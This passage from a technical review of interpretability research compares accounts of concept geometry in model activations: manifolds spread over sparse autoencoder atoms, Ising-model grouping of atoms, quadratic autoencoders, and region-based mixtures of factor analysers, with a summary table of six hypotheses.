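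Bhalla and colleagues found that no small group of atoms captured a manifold. As they added atoms, the variance explained kept rising until the group was much larger than the number of dimensions the manifold fills. Single atoms mostly responded to limited stretches of a manifold. On the manifold for calendar years, some atoms were active on years with the same last digit, while others marked the decade. The researchers conclude that current autoencoders dilute manifolds, preserving their shape only across many partly redundant atoms.

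They also steered the model along the manifolds. For temperature, they sorted the prompts into bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and moved another prompt's activation in straight steps from one average to the next. The probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly along the way, which suggests that the model uses this arrangement.

This experiment does not favour manifolds over landmarks, because every step is a convex combination of two averages. The midpoint between neighbouring days still lies at 90% of the circle's radius, so the path hardly leaves the circle. Steering straight from Monday to Thursday would separate the two accounts better, because the midpoint of that path lies at only 22% of the radius. Under the manifold account, no activation there is valid, but under the landmark account the midpoint is an ordinary mixture inside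 a tile with the days as corners.

### Finding the groups from activity alone

If a manifold is spread over many atoms, someone has to work out which atoms belong together. Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe interacting magnets. Each atom i gets a value sᵢ of 1 if it is active and −1 if it is not, and the probability of a pattern of activity is

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ), with the first sum over pairs of atoms.

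The number hᵢ accounts for how often atom i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if atoms i and j tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, after allowing for all the other atoms. Two atoms that co-occur only because both depend on a third should have a coupling near zero. Bhalla and colleagues group atoms with strong couplings of either sign, then check whether each group's codes vary in only a few dimensions.

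On Llama, this recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as one they had not looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. In a small comparison on nine atoms from three known manifolds, the couplings and a simpler measure of co-activation both separated the manifolds clearly. Cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used to find the weekday circle, did not separate them clearly.

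However, negative couplings are not specific to manifolds. Atoms for dog breeds also exclude one another, and Engels and colleagues treat such exclusion as a reason to split a feature into simpler ones. Checking the number of dimensions would rule out categories whose atoms point in unrelated directions, but not separate atoms for the seven weekdays that happen to form a circle.

### Would curvature excuse any failure?

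Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved geometry explains several known problems with sparse autoencoders. Many different sets of atoms can tile the same curve equally well, so two training runs can produce different atoms without either being wrong. Steering is brittle because each atom covers only one stretch of a curve, and pushing an activation far along that atom's direction moves it off the manifold.

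They support the claim about training runs by comparing the features of different autoencoders. The directions of the atoms matched poorly, but the codes for inputs from a single manifold matched well, as expected if the shape is stable and the tiling isn't. But the concept is almost the only thing that varies across such inputs, so any accurate autoencoder has to follow it, whether the manifold is curved or straight.

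Instability does not imply curvature either. Most autoencoders missed even the straight directions in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. The archetypal method made dictionaries for DINOv2 far more stable without changing the network. Even in Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found atoms with mixed selectivity along sentence length, though they list sentence length as a line.

Without further limits, the manifold account could absorb almost any result. A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of activations, and a search that finds no compact group of atoms counts as dilution. The account becomes testable if it has to predict where the failures occur:

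- Atoms on strongly curved manifolds should vary more between runs than equally common atoms for straight ones, such as temperature.
- Steering with a single atom should fail sooner where the manifold bends more sharply.
- Activations should occur between the known points, with meanings in between.

Gupta and colleagues found that the weekday ring failed the last of these tests. The account can therefore be shown to be wrong about a particular concept once someone specifies what should lie between the points.

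### Quadratic features

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, change the detector so that one feature can cover a whole curved shape. An ordinary atom is active on one side of a flat boundary. A quadratic feature multiplies the entries of the activation in pairs and adds up the weighted products:

z = aWaᵀ

Here W is a table of weights, one for each pair of neurons. The simplest version is the square of a linear score, z = (w · a)². Adding or subtracting several squares gives a composite feature whose boundary can be an ellipsoid or a hyperboloid.

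If x and y are the coordinates in the plane of the weekday circle, the composite feature z = x² + y² is 1 for all seven days. It detects that a weekday is present, and x and y show which one. Doing both would take several ordinary atoms.

The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the products of all pairs of the activation's entries instead of the activation itself. These products are the same for a and −a, so the sign is lost. A pair such as white and black shirts would need only one quadratic feature instead of two opposite atoms, but the feature's value would not indicate whether a shirt is white or black.

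Dooms and colleagues trained these autoencoders mainly on the small language model Qwen 3.5 0.8B and got similar results on Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B. Features with unrestricted W reconstructed best, followed by composite features and then single squares. In most layers and versions, the quadratic autoencoders beat an ordinary TopK autoencoder with 32 active atoms. Five dimensions were enough to describe most composite features well.

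The comparison favours the quadratic method because it measures errors in the products, which the TopK autoencoder was not trained to reconstruct. Dooms and colleagues convert the TopK error to the same scale, which roughly doubles it, but this does not correct for the difference in training. The quadratic autoencoders also have no fixed limit on the number of active features, so the result does not show that their descriptions are as sparse.

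Autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties agreed on only 15–50% of individual features, although the subspaces they covered agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Bhalla and colleagues attribute a similar pattern to manifolds. However, straight directions could also produce it, since any two autoencoders that reconstruct well must cover the directions in which activations vary most. Dooms and colleagues have not yet tested whether removing a quadratic feature changes the model's behavior.

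### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe activation space as a map of overlapping regions. They use a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model in which each region has a centre and a few directions of its own:

a = μ + uW + noise

Here μ is the centre of the region, W holds ten local directions, and u measures how far the activation lies along each. The model assigns each activation a probability of belonging to every region, so regions have no sharp edges. Within a region, activations become less likely with distance from the centre.

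They trained models with 1,000 to 32,000 regions on 100 million activations from each of several layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. One broad region covered films, and its local directions separated genres. A narrow region covered the word "National", and its local directions separated the word's contexts. The meaning of a direction therefore depends on its region, whereas an atom in an ordinary dictionary is supposed to mean the same thing everywhere.

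In the comparison with sparse autoencoders, Shafran and colleagues found that on average 75% of the active autoencoder atoms were not directly interpretable from the text, while regions and local directions usually were. Steering towards a region's centre also worked better than steering with atoms in most settings, and typically scored about twice as high for coherence and match to the concept.

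Some of the steering advantage may come from the method of steering. Shafran and colleagues move the activation part of the way to the centre:

new activation = (1 − α)a + αμ, with α between 0 and 1.

This path ends near the average of real activations, but adding a large multiple of an atom may not. A fairer comparison would move the activation towards the average of all activations in which a given atom is active.

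Regions also describe sums of independent concepts poorly. Suppose category, position and depth each have ten values. A dictionary needs 30 atoms to describe them, but a map of fixed points needs 1,000, one for each combination. Local directions can account for some of these combinations, but each region has only ten such directions. When Bhalla and colleagues trained a mixture of factor analysers on Llama 3.1 8B, it explained only about 55% of the variance, compared with at least 84% for their ordinary autoencoders.

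In a related result, Bhalla and colleagues prove that if a single set of landmarks covers the sums of points from two manifolds, the landmarks need not lie near either manifold. They note that separating the concepts would require a separate set of weights for each, as in a Minkowski sum. This supports the use of several tiles in the MRH, but not the claim that tiles are convex.

None of these language-model studies tests its account on DINOv2. The closest evidence from vision is that the atoms of SpaDE, the distance-based autoencoder by Hindupur and colleagues, match single image classes well. The spatial hypothesis of Mencattini and colleagues comes from DINOv2, but it still relies on directions. The table compares the six accounts. Its last column lists results that would favour one account over the others, most of which researchers have not yet looked for.

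| Account | What a concept is | What bounds it | Main evidence | Observation that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear representation hypothesis (LRH) | A direction | Nothing limits its strength | Language and vision | Concepts vary independently, and each direction has the same effect in every context |
| LRH with spatial coupling | A direction whose activity is partly shared by neighbouring patches | Nothing limits its strength, but training penalises patchy codes | Vision | At equal sparsity and reconstruction error, codes that use neighbours match labelled concepts better |
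| Minkowski Representation Hypothesis | A landmark, or a mixture of landmarks within a tile | The weights in a tile add up to one | Vision | The weights in a tile chosen in advance add up to one on new images |
| Sums of manifolds | A point on a curve or surface | The extent of the curve or surface | Language | Activations with intermediate meanings lie along the curve but not across its interior |
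| Quadratic features | A weighted sum of squared scores | An ellipsoid, a hyperboloid or a pair of planes | Language | Removing one quadratic feature removes a concept that no flat boundary can isolate |
| Local regions | A region with its own centre and directions | No sharp edge, but activations become rarer away from the centre | Language | The same direction changes different properties in different regions |
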